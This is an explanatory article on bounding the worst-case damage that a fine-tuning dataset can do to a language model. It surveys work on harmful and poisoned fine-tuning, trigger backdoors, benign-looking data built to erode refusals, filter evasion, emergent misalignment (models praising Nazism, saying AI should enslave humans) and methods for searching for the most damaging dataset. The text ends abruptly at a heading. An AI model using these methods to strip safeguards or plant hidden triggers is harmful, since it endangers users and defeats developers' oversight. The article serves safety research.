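# Bounding the worst-case behavioural damage a fine-tuning dataset could cause

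## What does it mean to bound the damage a fine-tuning dataset could do?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a legal assistant or a customer-service agent, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers who publish a model, or who sell fine-tuning as a service, therefore have to ask before release how much damage the worst dataset somebody might train it on could do.

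Some researchers search for damaging datasets, and each one they find shows that the worst case is at least that bad. Others try to prove certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no dataset within stated limits can do more than a given amount of damage. People confuse the two kinds of evidence fairly often, so it helps to define the quantity they both bound.

### How training changes a model

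A language model is a long list of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. The model uses these weights to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights where its predictions are poor. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then shapes for use.

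Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. It mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, which is one reason it is so easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several cases, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing.

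In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. The training program computes a loss L, which is large when the model assigns low probability to the supplied answers, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η (the learning rate) for the size of the step. The rule works the same way whether the supplied answers are good or bad, so it can teach a model either to refuse requests or to comply with them.

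In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from supplied ones. A scoring rule rewards some answers and penalises others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. In this setting, "the dataset" means the tasks together with the scoring rule.

Either method can update all the weights, but most people with modest hardware use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each large weight matrix M and learns a correction PQ, so the layer uses M + PQ, where P and Q are long, thin matrices. If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that P has 16 columns and Q has 16 rows, the correction needs only about 131,000. In the usual procedure, which *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, P starts at zero, so the correction changes nothing at first, and PQ is added to M after training. On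 GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

### The worst case as a formula

The quantity of interest is

W = max over D ∈ 𝒟 of J(A(θ₀, D))

Training the weights θ₀ on a dataset D with a training procedure A produces new weights, A(θ₀, D). A damage measure J gives the new model a score that is higher the more harmful the model is. W is the highest score that any dataset in the admissible set 𝒟 can produce, where 𝒟 contains every dataset the person fine-tuning could use.

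Changing any part of the formula can change W, and published experiments show by how much. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and searched for the training settings that produced the most harmful result. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. The scores below are the highest their searches found, but higher scores may be possible.

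The damage a dataset could do depends on the starting model θ₀. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.83 and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, although the searches on the two models differed somewhat. θ₀ includes any defence that a developer trains into the weights before release.

The bound also depends on the admissible set and the training procedure. Hossain and colleagues applied a defence called Booster to Qwen3-8B and then attacked the model at two strengths. When they limited harmful examples to 2% of the data and training to 64 steps, the best attack scored 0.07. Without those limits, it scored at least 0.82, so reporting only the weaker test would have greatly understated the possible damage.

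The procedure A covers the learning rate, the number of steps, the choice between full and low-rank training, and the random order of the examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful data fixed and trained for longer, and in most cases the defended models' resistance wore away. They also cite earlier work in which Qi and colleagues overturned published conclusions about two defences by changing details such as the random seed. A careful definition of W therefore either fixes the seed or averages J over many seeds.

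The damage measure J needs the most thought. If it counts only compliance, a model that answers every dangerous question with confident nonsense can get a high score. Hossain and colleagues saw something close to this when they maximised harmfulness alone, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include a utility constraint, which counts a damaged model only if it keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. One way to write this into the formula is to set J to the harm score when the model meets the constraint and to zero otherwise.

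### Who chooses the data, and who runs the training

What belongs in 𝒟 and whether A is fixed both depend on how people access the model. Most of the research concerns one of three settings.

With open weights, the attacker chooses everything. Zloczower and colleagues list the data, the objective, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates, all of which the attacker picks after the developer has committed to a defence. The maximum then runs over procedures as well as datasets:

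W_open = max over A ∈ 𝒜 and D ∈ 𝒟 of J(A(θ₀, D))

where 𝒜 is the set of procedures the attacker can afford. It would be a mistake to set 𝒜 by the typical user. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort actors into four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with the resources of a developer. They point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and re-release the result for ordinary users to download. The strongest actor willing to publish thus sets the risk for everybody else, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

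In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads data and the developer runs the training on its own servers. The developer fixes A, can limit the size of the upload, and can screen the data or test the finished model before handing over access. *Surgery* (2026) describes a common version of the problem, in which a share p of the uploaded examples is harmful, the rest are benign, and the developer cannot separate them. The developer's control shrinks 𝒟 but does not by itself make W small. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning interface.

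The last setting is a trusted dataset with a few bad examples. A company collects n examples from mostly honest sources, and an attacker inserts or alters up to k of them. This is data poisoning, and k (or the share k/n) is the poisoning budget. The admissible set is every dataset that differs from the clean one in at most k examples. This set is still very large, but all its members are close to a known dataset, and a proof can use that closeness. Certificates against poisoned data address this setting.

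*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, in which an attacker publishes a poisoned low-rank adapter for others to merge into their models. For bounding damage, this resembles the open-weights case, because the attacker controlled all the training that produced the adapter.

If one admissible set contains another, the larger set's worst-case damage is at least as high, because it includes every dataset in the smaller set. A guarantee for open weights would therefore also cover a hosted service that ran one of the same training procedures and accepted only some of the same datasets. The reverse does not hold, so a certificate for ten poisoned examples among ten thousand gives no protection against an attacker who writes all ten thousand.

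### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose a red team (people who attack a model to test it) finds a dataset D₁ in the admissible set that produces a damage score of 0.84. Then W, the maximum score over that set, is at least 0.84. This lower bound rises only if the team finds a worse dataset, no matter how long it searches.

An upper bound is a claim about every dataset in 𝒟, including those nobody has thought of. A developer cannot in practice establish one by trying every dataset, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a dataset of only 10,000 tokens (a hundred short examples) has 10^50,000 possible versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls exhaustive testing of fine-tuning attacks, across both training settings and data, computationally prohibitive. The developer therefore needs a proof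 that argues from stated assumptions and covers all the datasets at once.

Consider a hypothetical developer whose damage measure runs from 0 to 1. Its red team runs 40 searches, and the best of them scores 0.84. A mathematician then proves, for the same θ₀, A, 𝒟 and J, that no admissible dataset can score above 0.95. Now

0.84 ≤ W ≤ 0.95

Without the certificate, the most we can say is that 0.84 ≤ W ≤ 1, where the upper bound is just the top of the scale. A forty-first search might find 0.91 and raise the lower bound, but no number of further searches can lower the upper bound.

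Suppose instead that all 40 searches by skilled attackers score below 0.10. This is loose statistical evidence that the next attacker will also score low, and the model might be safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely future attackers resemble the red team. Mathematically, the searches show only that W lies between the best score found and 1.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view of AI evaluations generally. The worst behaviours testers find typically give only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, and established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about worst-case risk.

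The field uses these terms more loosely. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests of a model's answers give a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, which is correct, and that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds", which makes sense only for weaker attacks such as prompting. A model fine-tuned for harm will usually do worse things than the same model under clever prompting, so its score is a cautious estimate of what prompting can achieve. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. For the damage that fine-tuning itself can do, the tampering score is another lower bound, because the next attacker may tamper better.

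### Refusing less and being able to do more

Fine-tuning can cause two kinds of damage, and W behaves differently for each. A dataset can change a model's propensity, so that it stops refusing harmful requests it could already fulfil, and it can raise the model's capability, so that it becomes better at something dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in its malicious fine-tuning of OpenAI's gpt-oss, using anti-refusal training for the first and training in biology and cybersecurity for the second.

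A single damage score can conflate how often a model refuses harmful requests with how well it answers them. Hossain and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama 3 models reached higher harm scores after tampering than their base versions did, even though both refused at similar rates. The instruction-tuned models seem to have written better answers, but someone who saw only the harm scores might have concluded that their safeguards were weaker.

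Propensity has a natural ceiling, since the worst case is a model that never refuses. Fine-tuning gets many current models close to that ceiling, and an upper bound near 1 is of little use to a developer. Capability is harder to bound because it depends on what the data add. A dataset may contain knowledge that the developer kept out of pre-training, and the worst case then depends on how much of it an attacker can collect and how well the model can absorb it. This may be why filtering the pre-training data limits capability more than propensity. In the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, removing whole scientific domains puts fairly durable limits on a model, while removing examples of simple tendencies such as toxicity does not.

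If 𝒟 has no limits, the attacker can use any amount of data and train for any length of time. This amounts to retraining the network, so the starting weights hardly matter. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, low-rank adapters can turn a frozen transformer (the standard design for language models) into any other transformer of the same size, provided the rank is at least half the embedding size (the number of values the network uses to represent each token). The theorem shows only that suitable adapters exist, and leaves open whether training on any dataset would find them. Under those conditions, though, freezing the weights is not enough by itself to rule out a harmful model of that size.

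With an unrestricted admissible set, W comes close to measuring the most harmful model that anyone could train on that architecture, and a developer's safety work barely affects it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

The useful quantity is therefore W(c), the worst case over everything an attacker can do with resources c (money, data and expertise). Published threat models already limit these resources, though not all to the same level. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has millions of dollars of computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, likewise exclude attackers who could afford to train from scratch or to distil the model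 (train a new one to imitate it). At the low end, Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harmful data are then the more likely expense, but they consider it unclear whether obtaining those data would meaningfully hinder an attacker.

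## What kinds of training data damage a model's behaviour, and how much does it take?

In 2023, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of a model's safeguards. The price of harmful data matters little when an attacker needs so few examples. Researchers have since found that data with no harmful content can do some of the same damage, which makes it much harder to decide what an admissible set should exclude.

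### Openly harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. They measured damage as the share of answers that received the worst rating. Training on ten examples, each used five times, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. Training on a hundred examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0% respectively.

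The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama took five training steps. Ten examples can hardly teach a model the content of 330 different harmful answers, so the attack almost certainly damaged its tendency to refuse.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an openly harmful dataset as a baseline. The trained models had mean harm scores between 4.59 and 4.74 on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, using the same 1-to-5 scale but a different AI judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 1.01 before training.

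The damage also depends on the rest of the dataset. When Qi and colleagues mixed their hundred harmful examples with a hundred in which the model refuses, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. A developer that sells hosted fine-tuning could add such examples to every customer's data, although 23.0% is still far above the original model's 1.8%.

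The developer could also try to filter out the harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17% of the hundred harmful requests, but GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged every example. A good filter may therefore catch most openly harmful data. The worst-case damage would then depend on the data it misses.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt an entirely obedient persona. None of the filters they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the examples. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers that received the worst rating for harmfulness to 87.3% of harmful requests, and Llama did so for as many as 72.1%.

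This attack looks much weaker in the 2026 experiments, where Wang and colleagues trained their three models on the same kind of persona data and measured harm scores of 1.00 to 1.26 on AdvBench. The newer models may resist the attack better, but the tests may also have differed. Qi and colleagues kept the persona's instructions in the prompt during testing, while Wang and colleagues describe one fixed test procedure for all their datasets.

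People can weaken a model's safeguards without intending to. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of its answers that got the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. On Dolly, a similar collection, the share rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama's share rose by 11 to 19 percentage points after training on these datasets and on a set of instructions about images. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so some of it came from the training procedure rather than the data.

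Two suggested explanations are that the model may forget its safety training, and that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. A later section covers a third explanation, based on the curvature of the loss.

The newer evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a cleaned version of Alpaca did almost no damage on AdvBench, with scores between 1.00 and 1.13. Li and colleagues ran their own tests under uniform conditions and found that purely benign examples can compromise models trained to follow instructions. They also found that the strength of fine-tuning attacks in general depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with model size, so a developer cannot safely assume that a result for one model holds for another.

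### Harmless requests that the model tends to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* proposes an explanation of how harmless data could do as much damage as harmful data. A safety-trained model tends to refuse harmful requests, and training it to answer them moves it towards complying. Such models also refuse some harmless requests, for instance because they are worded like dangerous ones, and training a model to answer these moves it in the same direction. The damage depends on whether the model learns to answer only that sort of harmless request or to refuse less in general.

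To see when the change spreads, Wang and colleagues inserted words associated with danger into ordinary instructions and kept the original helpful answers. With four such words scattered through each instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 91% of the instructions before training. After training on the helpful answers, it also failed to refuse 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

Another version of the dataset placed the same four words together at the end of each instruction. The model initially refused 94% of these instructions, but after training it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. The paper's interpretation is that the model learned to ignore words in a predictable place, a shortcut it could not use when the words were scattered. A single scattered word also prevented this shortcut, but the model initially refused only 33% of those instructions, and after training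 it failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests. Serious damage therefore seems to require both a high initial refusal rate and no shortcut. Each figure comes from one training run, so only the large differences are informative.

For their main dataset, SafeOff, an automated search rewrote ordinary instructions so that the target model became more likely to refuse them. The dataset does not rely on inserted words, and the answers stayed the same. A safety classifier then removed about 8.7% of the pairs as harmful. Each cell in the table lists the mean harm scores after training for three sets of harmful requests, in the order AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

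| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 / 1.68 / 1.50 | 1.13 / 1.69 / 1.36 | 1.00 / 1.12 / 1.08 |
| Ordinary examples selected for their similarity to harmful data | 1.20 / 1.57 / 1.60 | 1.59 / 2.24 / 1.88 | 1.04 / 1.24 / 1.19 |
| SafeOff | 2.56 / 2.53 / 2.72 | 2.82 / 2.78 / 2.74 | 2.08 / 1.92 / 2.02 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 / 3.54 / 3.97 | 4.64 / 3.46 / 3.80 | 4.59 / 3.24 / 3.63 |

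SafeOff did more damage than the other harmless datasets in all nine comparisons, but less than the openly harmful one. Llama Guard, a content filter, flagged none of SafeOff's examples, compared with 0.6% of the ordinary instructions they came from.

How damaged a model appears can depend heavily on the measure used. After training on SafeOff, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no recognisable refusal to 94% of AdvBench requests, yet its mean harm score was only 2.82. Many of its answers must have given little harmful help even though they weren't refusals.

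Some direct evidence supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues prepared four versions of the same hundred instructions, which the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time before training. They kept the answers and the amount of training the same for each version. Harm scores after training were higher for the versions the model had refused more often, at 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively.

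A test meant to be more decisive was inconclusive. If the move from refusing to complying causes the damage, then training on the same rewritten instructions paired with refusals should leave the model safe. The models trained this way did refuse harmful requests, but they also refused 66.5% or 100% of harmless ones, so the researchers could not tell whether the explanation was right. The scores in the table are lower bounds on the worst case either way.

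### Narrow bad data that spreads to unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, which counting refusals would miss. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When they asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The rate for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%.

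Training models on insecure code made them misaligned in ways that went beyond code, an effect called emergent misalignment. These models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did not become misaligned in this broader way, and neither did models trained on secure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o with 240 prompts of their own. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly misaligned in both runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a drop in alignment in two Qwen models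 above that size, and in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Smaller models can also become misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. The medical data are closer in subject to the test questions about safety and harm, which probably explains part of the difference.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison of datasets, training eight open models on each of 13. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they computed

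Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards. If a model deceives in half of the tests before training and in three-quarters afterwards, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has risen by half of the room it had left. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

They found no clear relationship with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, well below the 200 billion at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from code. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. They did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

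Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may reflect the training method more than the model. Low-rank adaptation changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, which Domingues and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the result. The other layers use a different mechanism that the adapters did not modify, but an attacker with the weights could train those parts too.

A single misalignment rate can also fail to measure some of the damage. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the insecure-code dataset scored an average of 0.00 across their models on the original eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

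Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter model during training and concluded that early stopping would not work, because learning the coding task was too closely linked to becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven cases they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They could never do this with medical advice. Early stopping also protects only when the developer controls the training.

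The effect can be sensitive to superficial features of the data. A difference in answer length accounted for most of the apparent recovery in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), where a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. With length held equal, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Can anyone predict which narrow datasets will spread?

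Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations. The first is that the model already contains something like a misaligned persona, which narrow training strengthens. The second centres on the intent implied by the data. Betley and colleagues favoured this view because the same insecure code had no such effect when users in the training data asked for it, say for a class. The third concerns the training process itself. Researchers have tested these ideas on different models and data, so nobody has compared them fairly.

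Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment draws on a persona the model already had before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that shifting a model along one internal direction produced coherent but misaligned answers up to 20% of the time, while random shifts of the same size produced no misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted its alignment scores afterwards.

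These findings do not yet let a developer rank datasets by danger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also tested a score meant to do this, but it did not rank the two datasets that caused the most misalignment above the harmless control.

### Diluting the bad data

Bad examples usually arrive mixed with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Dilution seemed to prevent misalignment on the standard questions, where the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 even when 90% of the data were insecure code.

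They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as code, which resembled the training data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained even at 5%.

On average, more insecure code led to more misalignment under this prompt, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Testing only the largest permitted share of bad data may therefore not bound the damage.

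Later training on good data did not reliably remove the effect either. Models could still misbehave on code-like prompts after 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The original work had found it harmless to train on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues revisited this case and found that GPT-4.1 trained on such code became misaligned when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

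### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

An attacker can produce this kind of hidden behaviour deliberately. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines a trigger as a change to the input that activates the attacker's chosen behaviour. It can be a fixed phrase or something subtler, such as a writing style. The model should behave normally without the trigger. The review measures an attack's efficiency by how much data the attacker has to poison, and its persistence by how well the behaviour survives later training or defences.

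Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals that did not. On harmful requests without the trigger, the fine-tuned model gave the worst-rated answers 4.2% of the time, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger added, the rate was 63.3%. A damage measure J that is evaluated only on prompts without the trigger would miss nearly all of this damage.

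Researchers often state the amount of poisoned data in an attack as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text, and used poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. In every model, 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behaviour and 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

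The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they varied the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave similar results.

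A percentage limit therefore becomes weaker as datasets grow. If the limit is 1%, an attacker can poison 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000, but 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000. If an attack needs 250 examples regardless of dataset size, the limit blocks it in the smaller dataset but not in the larger one. A guarantee for triggered behaviour should state the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

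The share of damaging examples seems to matter more when there is no trigger. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of SafeOff examples in a dataset of 1,000. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to refuse 15% of AdvBench requests when SafeOff made up half of the data, 72% when it made up 90%, and 94% when it made up all of it. Good examples may counteract general damage because they show the model behaving well in the same kinds of situation. They rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so they do little to correct behaviour that depends on one.

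Even here, the share of SafeOff examples does not fully explain the damage. When Wang and colleagues added 2,000 dialogue summaries to 1,000 SafeOff examples, the same model failed to refuse 96% of requests. When they added 2,000 mathematics problems instead, it failed to refuse 56%. SafeOff made up a third of each mixture, but at a similar share of 30% in the smaller dataset, the model had failed to refuse only 15% of requests. This comparison is only suggestive because the added data were of different kinds, but a budget that states both the number of bad examples and the size of the dataset would be safer than one that states only one of these.

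Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. Further clean training weakened some of their triggers, and later safety training removed the ones they introduced in pre-training. Later training is less of an obstacle for an attacker who poisons the last round of fine-tuning.

### What a limit on harmful content leaves in

Suppose a developer allows only datasets that pass a content filter. The filter would exclude the openly harmful data, which raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AdvBench score from 1.01 to 4.64. SafeOff would pass the filter and raise the score to 2.82, about half as large an increase. The worst-case score for the filtered set is therefore at least 2.82.

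A stricter filter for visible content would not necessarily help. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could still cause misalignment after the removal of every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A human reviewer would probably find nothing to object to in such a dataset.

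The developer could instead check how often the model initially refuses the uploaded requests. This check would probably flag much of SafeOff. It would also reject some fairly safe data, because the instructions with danger words at the end had a very high refusal rate but did little damage. It would probably miss the number sequences, which give a model no obvious reason to refuse.

Tests on typical customer data also do not show how much damage seemingly harmless data can do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 on AdvBench after training on ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 2.82 after training on SafeOff, which came from the same collection with the answers unchanged.

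## How do researchers search for the most damaging dataset?

SafeOff came from a search for instructions the model tended to refuse, which is only an indirect way to search for damage. A direct search would choose examples by the damage that training on them causes. Nobody can do this exactly on a large model, so some researchers estimate how much damage each example would contribute and train only on those with the highest estimates. Others keep the data fixed and search over the training settings.

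### Two nested problems

An attacker starts with a pool of n candidate examples, z₁ to zₙ. Let wᵢ, the importance of example i, be 1 if the example goes into the dataset and 0 if it stays out. The attacker then wants to

maximise J(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ L(θ; zᵢ) over θ

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds model weights with a low loss on the chosen examples. The outer problem is to choose the examples that produce the trained model with the highest damage score. This nested structure makes it a bilevel problem. Fine-tuning usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so in practice θ*(w) means whatever weights the training procedure A produces.

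A pool of n examples contains 2ⁿ possible datasets, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. For a pool of 300 examples, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ datasets, and scoring each one requires a full training run, then generating and grading the model's answers. The problem becomes tractable for some simpler models whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as a later section explains, but a language model's loss is not convex.

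Researchers usually search a huge space by following a gradient, but they can't do that directly here because both J and w change in jumps. J is typically a count of the answers that a judge rates as harmful, so researchers replace it with a smooth stand-in, such as the model's loss on a few harmful answers. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the model's scores for a refusing first word and a complying one. Some methods also let wᵢ take values between 0 and 1. A dataset that scores as very harmful on the stand-in may do less damage when measured by J, so researchers have to train on it and measure J before they can claim a lower bound.

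### Predicting the damage from one training step

The cheapest approximation considers a single step of training on a single example z. That step moves the weights by −η∇L(θ₀; z). If the step is small, the damage changes by roughly the slope of J times the distance moved:

ΔJ ≈ −η ∇J(θ₀) · ∇L(θ₀; z)

A toy model with two weights might have ∇J = (2, −1), so damage rises as the first weight increases and falls as the second increases. Example A has the loss gradient (−3, 1). The dot product is 2 × (−3) + (−1) × 1 = −7, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the rule predicts that one step on A raises the damage by 0.07. Example B has the loss gradient (1, 2). Its dot product is 0, so the rule predicts that a step on B leaves the damage unchanged.

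If the effects of different examples added up, the attacker could use this rule to solve the outer problem by scoring each example and keeping the k highest. This would take n gradient computations instead of 2ⁿ training runs. Nearly all the data-scoring methods below assume that effects add up.

The rule becomes less accurate as training goes on, because both gradients change as the weights change. Hu and colleagues compare a version of it with the ideal measurement, the difference in safety between fine-tuning with and without the example, which takes too much compute to use in practice. They prove that the two agree up to an error of order Tη² after T training steps if the safety score is smooth, the updates are bounded and the learning rate η is small and constant. The predicted effect is of order η, so the relative error can grow in proportion to Tη, making the rule least reliable when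 training is long or the learning rate is high. Their theorem also averages the dot product over all the weights the model passes through, whereas their practical score uses only the starting weights and one test prompt.

Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. Two near-identical examples get almost the same score, but a model trained on one may learn little more from the other.

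### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example on the finished model instead of on the next step. Suppose the trainer gave example z slightly more importance and trained until the loss stopped falling. The damage would then change, per unit of added importance, by about

−∇J(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*; z)

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse enlarges the predicted movement in flat directions, where the other examples barely constrain the weights, and shrinks it in steep ones.

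Including curvature can reverse a ranking. Suppose the toy model's loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, with the same gradients as before. The influence of A is then 10.6 and that of B is 19.8. B appeared harmless under the one-step rule because its effects on the two weights cancelled out. With curvature included, the second weight moves much further than the first, so B becomes more damaging than A.

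For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations to apply the method to models of up to 52 billion weights. The formula holds for a strongly convex loss at its minimum, and Engstrom and colleagues note that it loses its guarantees elsewhere. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues add that developers rarely train neural networks to a minimum, that the usual repairs to H change the quantity being estimated, and that removing one example at a time can miss the effects of groups. An attacker assembling a dataset cares about these group effects.

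Tests of influence functions on language models have given mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported poor performance in most settings. In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

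### Differentiating through the whole training run

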